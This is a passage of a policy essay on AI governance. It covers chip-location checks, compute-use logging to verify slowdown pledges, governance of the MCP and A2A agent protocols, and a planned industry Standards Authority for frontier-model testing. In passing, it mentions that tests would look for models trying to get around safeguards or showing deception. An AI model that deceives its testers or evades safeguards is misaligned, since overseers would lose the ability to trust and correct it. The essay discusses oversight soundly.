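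Supporters of signal checks argue that they would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without such checks, export officials must either impose broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. The group also says the checks protect privacy, but that depends on the design. A landmark server needs only a signed reply and the time it took, while Fleet Intelligence collects much more.

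### China's objection

Chinese officials regard tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no means of disabling them remotely.

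The objection is partly self-serving, since China benefits from the smuggling and wants its companies to buy domestic chips. It is also partly valid, because a chip can respond to a landmark server without taking commands from it, but a buyer cannot easily verify that the firmware does nothing else. Later requirements may also be stricter. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. Buyers in other countries have reason to share China's suspicion after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. The best response is to publish the design and let outsiders try to break it.

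### Who writes the specification

If the March text becomes law, the Commerce Secretary will choose the mechanism after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Someone will then have to write a specification covering how quickly a chip must reply, who runs the landmark servers, how the chip protects its key and what happens if it stops replying. Nvidia is the obvious candidate to write it, because it designs most of the chips and already has working software. A busy agency with a one-year deadline might accept that software, Fleet Intelligence, as sufficient.

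This would be quick, and the result would probably work on most of the chips that matter. But Nvidia would be writing a test for its own customers, and it earns more when they pass, so it has a reason to prefer generous tolerances and few consequences for chips that don't report. If the official specification described the data that Nvidia's software collects, AMD and other chipmakers would have to imitate that software, and they might need Nvidia's permission to use any patented parts, as newcomers to GSM needed Motorola's. Nvidia would also learn a great deal about cloud companies, some of which design chips that compete with its own.

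The Commerce Department could avoid most of this by specifying the result instead of the method. For example, it could require any chip in a covered country to prove every week that it is within 300 kilometres of an approved landmark server, and to resist tampering by a skilled laboratory for a month. Each chipmaker could then meet the requirement in its own way. A public body or an independent company could run the landmark servers, so that no chipmaker would be judging its own customers. NIST could test the mechanisms, much as the US Navy ran its own trials of rival radio systems before the 1906 conference. The department is in a strong position because it grants the export licences, which are probably the closest equivalent a government will have, for AI chips, to the coastal sites that Marconi needed.

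### Recording what chips do

A regulator can know that a chip is in Virginia without knowing whether it is answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every job their chips perform. The main purpose of these records would be to slow AI development by making it possible to check whether a company has kept a promise to use less compute for building more capable models.

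Under the proposal, each company keeps a database of all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Every entry gives the number of hours, the type of chip and the period. The other fields depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Other fields in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, its code and datasets, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
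| Running models for customers | The customer's key or login, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the conversation feeds into training |
| Running models inside the company | The key, the model, the number of tokens, and any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, and the work being monitored |

The company also keeps the text of conversations, except where its policy is not to retain customers' data. The draft logging standards for high-risk systems would help little here, because they cover events in a single AI system, not how a company divides its chips among projects.

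The company then converts its chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. In Dean and Larsen's example, 66% of compute goes to improving capabilities, 19% to serving customers, 4% to detecting misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The company publishes figures like these every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor checks them.

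Dean and Larsen ask for the conversion ratios because the choice of ratio can change the result even when the company uses its chips in the same way. Suppose a company does its capabilities research on 50,000 new chips and serves customers with 100,000 H100s. If one new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the research takes 125,000 of 225,000 units, or 56%. If it counts as two, the research takes 50%. The right ratio depends on the work, since a new chip may be three times as fast as an H100 at training but only twice as fast at answering questions. NIST could measure the main chips on a few typical jobs and publish a table of ratios, which would be well within its traditional role.

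Sorting jobs by purpose is harder. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and admit they cannot give a precise definition. Their rule leaves a company less room to relabel its research, but a useful safety project could count against the company's limit because one of its findings happened to make models more capable. A company close to the limit might cut that project before cutting anything that brings in revenue.

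### How accurate the records would be

Dean and Larsen think that a company under enough pressure could game the basic version of their scheme. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to cheat, but nobody has built the system. In a blog post introducing the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

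If the 6% error applies to all the company's compute, and the company has the equivalent of a million H100s, an auditor could miss the work of 60,000 chips. Running for a year at 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times California's threshold for a frontier model. The records would therefore be good enough to show whether a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute, but not to prove that it had stopped training frontier models.

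Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, needs verified records of how companies allocate their computing power. Without them, a company could keep a promise on the computers that outsiders watch and break it on the rest. This seems right for any limit on what goes into AI research. The argument gives a government less reason to demand the records if it does not want to impose such limits, and the current American administration has shown little interest in imposing them.

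The records would be useful even without a plan to slow AI, because they would preserve the data needed to count training compute. An auditor with the full log could calculate a model's total under both the EU's and California's rules, with or without the compute used for synthetic data and discarded runs. The company would not have to decide in advance which jobs to record, and a regulator that changed its counting rule could apply the new rule to existing models.

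The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. The log would hold a company's code, its datasets and a record of which research ideas it considered worth the most chips, so companies will resist giving outsiders access, and a foreign intelligence service would want to obtain it. Auditors could work on the company's premises and take away only totals, but someone would still have to vouch for the auditors. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the frameworks they publish under SB 53, so that misreporting would carry some penalty, and later move them to financial reports or a dedicated regulation with heavier penalties. The first step would need no new law, but it would expose a company to more legal risk than competitors with vaguer frameworks.

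## Protocols that connect AI agents

Anyone can write a protocol that lets AI agents exchange messages, whereas only a few companies can make advanced chips. Two widely used protocols each began inside a single company. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI systems to outside tools, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Both became popular without a vote by national standards bodies, which makes them the clearest current example of company specifications becoming de facto standards.

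### From a user's request to a tool's answer

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant whether she is free at three on Thursday. Another company runs her online calendar and has set up an MCP server, a program that gives AI systems a list of tools for using the calendar. The list includes each tool's name, description and required inputs. The assistant's software fetches the list and gives it to the model along with the woman's question. The model picks a tool called "find events" and fills in the day and time.

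The software then sends the server a web request. An example request in Willison's *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026) contains the protocol version, the message type (a tool call), the tool's name, the inputs, and the name and version of the software that sent it. The server finds nothing scheduled for three on Thursday and returns an empty list. The model reads the list and tells the woman she is free.

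Until July 2026, software using MCP had to open a session with a separate request, then attach the session's number to every call. The July version removed sessions. Each request now contains everything the server needs, so a company can spread requests across any number of machines.

If the woman then asks for a physiotherapy appointment, the assistant can use A2A. The clinic's agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. The assistant reads the card and hands over the task. The clinic's agent then decides how to do the job, perhaps by calling the clinic's own tools over MCP, whereas an assistant using MCP chooses the exact operation itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that engineers previously had to write custom code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks. Connecting ten such agents that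 way takes 45 custom links, one per pair, while a shared protocol needs only ten connections.

### Identity, permission and records

The MCP request includes the name of the software that sent it, but the sender fills in that name, so it doesn't prove who sent the request. MCP's separate authorisation rules build on OAuth, which lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards. The assistant can use the signature to check that the clinic's card is genuine, but not whether the agent will do what the card describes.

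Permission gets harder to track when agents delegate to other agents. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software, notes that OAuth can support one party acting for another but does not fully cover chains in which agent A delegates to B, which then calls on C. Suppose a woman lets her AI assistant spend up to €80. The assistant asks two booking agents to find an appointment and passes the €80 limit to both. If each books a session for €80, she owes €160, although neither agent broke its limit. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, a body that develops log-in standards, argues that agents should carry cryptographic proof of what a person authorised and within what limits. Such proof would prevent the double booking only if someone also kept a running total of spending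 across the agents.

The July version of MCP leaves retries and monitoring to other layers of software, according to InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026). If the clinic's reply gets lost and the assistant repeats its request, the clinic may book the woman twice unless it has its own way to recognise repeats. An investigator would then see two valid bookings. The old session number at least linked the calls within a session, but companies now have to add their own case number to do that.

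Willison recalls that MCP lost some of its appeal when developers realised that an agent with a command line and internet access could do most of the same things more flexibly. But Willison calls such access "fraught with risk" and considers MCP tools easier to audit and control.

### From companies to foundations

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A two months later. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation to host MCP, along with projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A moved there in August 2026. By then the new foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

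The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists eight people. The chair is from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and the treasurer is from Google. OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Bloomberg have one seat each, and a Shopify employee represents the "gold" members, a tier that cost $200,000 to join, according to The Stack. Anthropic therefore has one of the eight seats on the board that decides the budget and which projects to host.

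Control over MCP itself is much more concentrated. MCP's governance rules let two lead maintainers veto any technical decision and appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who works there. The six other core maintainers include engineers from AWS and OpenAI, and at least one more from Anthropic.

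Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to these rules, so the six other core maintainers could not call a vote on abolishing the veto even if they all wanted to. A proposed change needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that hosts MCP.

MCP's team introduced this structure in July 2025, five months before the donation, and kept it afterwards. The posts belong to individuals, not companies, which the team says is meant to prevent any single organisation from taking control. Maintainers can therefore change jobs without losing their posts, but OpenAI and Google have no right to a seat.

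Google gave up more control over Agent2Agent (A2A). The protocol's rules as of March 2026, before it changed foundations, gave Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM one vote each on its committee. Four members made a quorum, so three votes could decide a question at a meeting. The committee was due to choose its own new composition around December 2026, 18 months after the project began, so the eight suppliers would decide whether smaller firms or customers got a vote.

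### What the originator keeps

The donation did remove some of Anthropic's power over MCP. LF Projects now sets the rules for using the trademark. The Apache licence lets anyone copy and change the specification and use its contributors' relevant patents for free, which makes MCP much cheaper to build on than GSM was. The licence does not cover patents held by companies that did not contribute.

Anthropic has kept most of its advantage in setting the technical direction. If Anthropic and OpenAI wanted incompatible features for their assistants, two people with close ties to Anthropic would have the final say. Even if they were fair, they would probably understand Anthropic's needs best. The rules require these two to explain their reasoning publicly, and require the maintainers to record decisions where all maintainers can see them.

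OpenAI's ability to leave is probably a stronger restraint. It could copy the MCP specification under another name, and if Google and Microsoft followed, Anthropic would lose much of what it gained by making MCP popular. A small company could also legally copy MCP, but it would have to persuade thousands of server operators to support its version.

A project can also join a foundation while its original developer continues to host the code. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page lists Agent Skills, another Anthropic invention, which packages instructions for agents, but the page links to its code on Anthropic's GitHub account.

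### What the adoption figures show

By December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls at Neon, a database company, have grown by about 14% a week since August. At that rate, they multiply almost fivefold in twelve weeks (1.14¹²).

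These figures show growth but not the starting level, and some of the rise at OpenAI came from ChatGPT's wider support for connected tools. One request can also produce several calls. The figures are still good evidence that MCP is a de facto standard, because Anthropic's main competitor relies on it heavily.

The evidence for A2A is weaker. More than 150 organisations back it, but backing a protocol takes little effort. Google, Microsoft and AWS support it in their cloud platforms, so customers can use it, but this does not show how many do. Huawei's decision to make A2A the protocol between Celia, its phone assistant, and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS operating system is more informative. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers the same way.

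Protocols for shopping and payments are less settled. The Agentic AI Foundation's index of articles describes several, including UCP, AP2 and x402, that handle different parts of a purchase, but none covers all of it.

### What governments and standards bodies have done

The main American effort is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISSI, then still called CAISI, launched in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

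1. Help industry develop agent standards, and promote American leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source protocols that their communities develop and maintain.
3. Fund and carry out research on agent security and identity.

The second pillar suits MCP and A2A well because it leaves protocol writing to developers and offers them help. The announcement also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance", which may make foreign companies warier of that help.

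NIST asked for comments on agent security in January. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) puts the number of substantive responses at more than 80. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them much safer. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, wanted NIST to build on existing security standards instead of starting new ones, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops log-in standards, saw a gap between the detailed answers that agents expect from identity systems and the systems that organisations have installed.

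NIST's output since then has been advisory. It published an analysis of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues), and two blog posts on agent identity. In the August post, NIST warned developers against outdated security practices and noted that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. The October post was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury nevertheless expects NIST's work to influence government purchasing and the supervision of banks.

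NIST's cybersecurity centre is also planning a project on agent identity and is considering MCP as one of the standards for it. But the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. A bank could use the results to keep track of its own agents, but the clinic would get less help in deciding whether to trust a stranger's assistant. That problem is harder, and it is the one that a protocol between companies most needs to solve.

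The IETF is working on parts of that problem. One of its groups is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity to websites, and another lets publishers state whether AI systems may use their content (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). Flanagan, who attended the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that two groups discussed agent identity and a preliminary session covered how to trace delegation from one agent to the next. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, hosts work on WebMCP, a way for a website to offer tools directly to a visiting agent. The ITU, where governments vote, is also active in AI standards, but MCP and A2A spread without its approval.

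The protocols Chinese companies use partly show China's position. In February 2026, Huawei became a paying gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol used on Huawei's phones. Any separate Chinese standard for agents would have to work alongside A2A or give Huawei and Tencent a reason to replace it.

### Waiting for the designs to settle

The protocols' short history partly supports CCIA's warning. If a government had in early 2026 required MCP servers to log session numbers, either the July redesign would have made the rule meaningless within months or the rule would have blocked the redesign. A2A's first stable version also broke older software. For example, a program that expected the status "working" now receives "TASK_STATE_WORKING", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. Industry also reduced fragmentation on its own when IBM gave up its competing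 protocol.

The case for waiting to set standards is weaker for identity and permission than for message formats. Message formats change every few months, but there will still be a need to know who authorised a payment, and NIST describes many of these identity and permission problems as decades old. When Google handed over A2A in June 2025, the companies involved already planned further standards for agent identity and delegated decisions, according to The Decoder. Signed agent cards were a step forward, but in November 2026 the IETF was still holding a preliminary session on tracing delegation.

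### Acting before a protocol is entrenched

Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, argues that the protocols between agents are the most likely chokepoint in AI, comparable to the directory of internet names that the American government oversaw for decades. Pyzyk thinks governments have only a short time to shape these protocols, and recommends more research funding and a stronger CAISI. Others would go further and impose legal requirements for security and interconnection while the protocols are still new.

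So far, an interconnection duty would have changed little about the protocols themselves. Anthropic benefits when rivals adopt MCP, whereas Marconi refused messages from rivals' equipment. But an open protocol does not require companies to accept every request that follows it. The calendar company could accept requests from two large assistants and reject a new one that follows the specification perfectly, much as Marconi stations refused messages from Prince Henry's ship in 1902. Regulators should therefore watch for refusals by companies with many users and be ready to impose an interconnection duty on them.

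Security duties are more urgent because every new server adds to the work of introducing them. If an update takes two working days per server, updating 10,000 servers takes 20,000 working days. The July redesign shows that MCP can still be changed, but server operators wanted that change because it made growth cheaper. Adding proof of permission or a shared case number would cost them money and mostly help other people, such as the woman with two bookings.

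A government could reduce the risk of locking in a bad design by requiring a result instead of a format. For example, it could require any company whose agent spends a customer's money to be able to show who authorised the payment, up to what amount, and which agents passed the request along. The July redesign would not have affected such a rule. Companies would still need a tested way to comply when requests pass between companies, so NIST should extend its identity project to outside agents before a regulator sets a deadline.

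## The frontier companies' plan for a Standards Authority

Anthropic and Google handed their agent protocols to foundations that other companies also help run. But they and OpenAI plan to found their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set standards for the safety testing of frontier models. They had first wanted the US government to oversee it. According to press reports, they decided to go ahead without the government after a White House plan stalled.

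### From Evian to a private authority

On 17 June 2026 the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, at a summit in Evian, France. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". Brookings calls the proposal self-serving, since a single set of rules would suit the companies. It would also spare governments from testing the same model separately.

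In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis set out how the body would work. It would choose benchmarks and set the scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, for attempts to get around safeguards, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

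Hassabis would apply these rules to open and closed models from any country, whereas the White House's unpublished framework reportedly covers only closed ones. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

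The White House was interested at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in the proposal. But the draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, and President Trump later dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

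The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that they were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

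Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce the standards. By early December there was still no public sign of a launch. The September reports rely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has confirmed only that the three companies were working on the idea, so the name, tasks and timetable could change.

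### How FINRA works

Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, which the industry pays for and helps to run under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

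With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must by law join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA therefore depends on the industry for money, but no single firm can cut FINRA's budget by leaving unless it also stops trading securities for the public. Public governors, who come from outside the industry, must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board.

If FINRA's examiners find that a broker has hidden losses from clients, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the broker's firm and bar the broker from the industry, but it cannot send anyone to prison. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can rewrite them, and can remove directors who fail to enforce them.

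| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, later a condition of selling in the United States | Voluntary |
| Funding | Members' fees, other charges and fines | Mostly industry | Not announced, but presumably the founders |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | An independent majority, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers | Not announced |
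| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans | Eventually, exclusion from the American market | Not announced |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |

From what the companies have disclosed so far, the Authority would write rules and take industry funding, as FINRA does, but no government agency would oversee it as the SEC oversees FINRA. The law requires brokers to obey FINRA, and the public has some reason to trust it because the SEC can overrule it. Without legal force or that oversight, the Authority would be closer to a trade association with a testing programme.

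Leaving the government out has one legal advantage. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may exercise. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier considers whether an AI equivalent would survive such a challenge. A purely private Authority would exercise no government power, so it would avoid this problem but could not keep a dangerous model off the market.

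### How concentration shapes standards

Three companies can plan such a body because a few firms build the strongest AI models, control much of the computing power that large-scale tests require, and employ many of the people who know how to run those tests. Outsiders need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, so they learn mostly from the models, tools and settings that developers let them use. When a committee looks for a workable test, only the companies' procedures have a track record, so the resulting standard tends to describe what the leading firms already do.

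The claim about expertise is mostly right. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants mandatory rules, accepts that deep technical expertise sits inside the frontier companies. But OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no private company can replicate. To judge whether a model would really help someone make a nerve agent, a tester must know which steps are difficult, and the people who know that best often work for governments. The companies' advantage is larger for tests of coding or AI research.

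Outsiders' dependence on the companies for access also doesn't determine how they test. NIST wrote its benchmark guideline without owning a frontier model, and METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that work with the leading companies, use software that the British government released for free. In these cases, methods spread from governments to the evaluators.

Company preferences seem to have more influence over numbers, such as how long a test may take. The June executive order, revised after industry objected, set a limit of 30 days instead of 90. Hassabis used the same figure in July without giving a reason. Thirty days may be long enough, but the figure began as a political compromise. If the Authority adopts it too, it will start to look like established practice.

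### Evaluators inside the companies

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy complain that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some evaluators work inside their companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and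 publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Having someone there all year is an improvement because that person can see how a model behaves before the company has prepared it for release, and how managers react to a bad result. A 30-day test shows neither. The year-round presence also weakens the argument that companies limit outsiders to finished products.

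The evaluators are less independent than bank examiners. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. The evaluators therefore still depend on the companies, although on much better terms than before. Both companies also chose METR, so if its methods miss a problem, the checks at both may miss it. The first report that seriously embarrasses a company will be a good test of the evaluators' independence, particularly if the company has to decide soon afterwards whether to renew the arrangement.

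### Why a few firms can agree more easily

Concentration also makes agreement easier. Among three companies there are only three pairs that might disagree, compared with 435 among thirty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis already agreed on a rough framework of outside testing before release and a single American-led system that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. JTC 21, by comparison, took years to finish its first standard.

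But small groups can agree quickly on something weak. Suppose the three founders report serious incidents to outsiders within 3, 15 and 30 days, and none will accept a stricter deadline than its own. If every founder has to consent, the standard will be 30 days. With majority voting, it could be 15. Only a body that can overrule most of its members could get to 3. The Authority's voting rules will therefore matter as much as the number of firms in it. Agreeing quickly still has value, because a 30-day rule next spring may prevent more harm than a 3-day rule in 2029.

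An agreement among three companies doesn't bind a fourth. Meta's Alexandr Wang was at the Evian lunch, but Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had advised Trump against the idea. If the three companies hold back each model for 30 days of tests and Meta does not, Meta gains a month on every release. The three would then have to accept the disadvantage, shorten the tests or ask the government to make them compulsory, as Hassabis first proposed.

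### Who pays the examiner

The most serious worry about industry funding comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could hire another. The agencies gave top grades to securities that later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to companies paying for their own evaluators.

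A single Authority would avoid part of the problem because companies could not turn to a more lenient rival, but they could still withhold money. If three founders paid equal shares, one company could take away a third of the budget, which no brokerage firm can do to FINRA. Multi-year funding commitments and a board that the founders do not control would help. Even at FINRA, Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which governors who are supposed to represent the public gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

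The plan to certify outside auditors could fully recreate the rating agencies' problem. If the Authority certifies five auditing firms and lets each developer pick and pay one, the strictest firm will lose customers. The Authority could prevent this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. This rule would be much easier to adopt at the start than after developers had settled on auditors they liked.

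### Companies outside the group

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

Hassabis's framework offers smaller companies some protection. It would exempt models below the frontier threshold, such as those from start-ups and universities. Any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a strong enough model, and open-source developers would have a voice on the board. These protections work well for a company that stays small but help less when it is about to cross the threshold, because testing and security would take a larger share of its revenue than of a bigger company's. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $200 million in sales would spend 10% of its revenue on them, while one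 with $20 billion would spend 0.1%.

The content of the tests can also favour established designs. Hassabis says testers should check, among other practices, whether a model generates text that people can read to understand its reasoning. The safety argument for this is good, but a newcomer whose model reasons in some other way would fail however safe the model was, and the founders would have no commercial reason to find an alternative check. An AI standard could let such a developer show by other evidence that people can oversee its model, just as the 1906 radio treaty made an exception for new inventions.

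### Antitrust law and the slowdown

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers cite the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as evidence of the agreement.

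Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover talks about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. A "moat" here is a barrier that protects a leading firm from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and exemptions at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

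Competition law treats the two halves of Hassabis's proposal quite differently. When competitors agree on how to test a product, courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, but they will often condemn an agreement to produce less or release later without weighing either. A body that wrote test methods would therefore face fairly little legal risk, unless it also told its members when to stop training.

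Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Court rejected this defence. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

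Existing antitrust law also gives the Authority a financial reason to admit Cohere and Meta. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times the loss. Under a 2004 statute, a standards body pays only the actual loss if it notifies the government and has open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The statute does not protect the companies that take part. The Authority would probably not qualify if its three founders wrote the standards among themselves.

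Companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980 the makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring tried to keep plastic pipes out of the main American electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members voted against the plastic pipes by 394 to 390. A manufacturer of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law.

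Antitrust law therefore gives the companies little reason to give up on common test methods, but good reason to leave any slowdown to the government, which can order one by law without an agreement among competitors.

### Enforcement without a regulator

The Authority could refuse to certify a developer, publish its failings or expel it. These penalties would hurt if customers, insurers or governments required a certificate, but until then a developer could leave. ARI argues that developers need more than this because some have backed away from their own safety commitments over the past year. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance, where self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

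California's SB 53 might give the Authority's standards some legal force without any new law, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer whose framework promised to meet the Authority's incident reporting standard could face a penalty for missing that standard's deadline. But three companies would be writing the standards that the state then enforces against them, so they might make them lenient.

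The Long-Term Stock Exchange has come closer to copying FINRA's legal position. On 1 December it filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Companies would need an annual independent examination and would report publicly on their AI risk policies and safeguards. Like FINRA, American stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations, so the SEC has to approve such rules, and an exchange can remove a company that breaks them. But an exchange can bind only the companies that list their shares on it, and a frontier developer could list elsewhere.

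### An American body for the world

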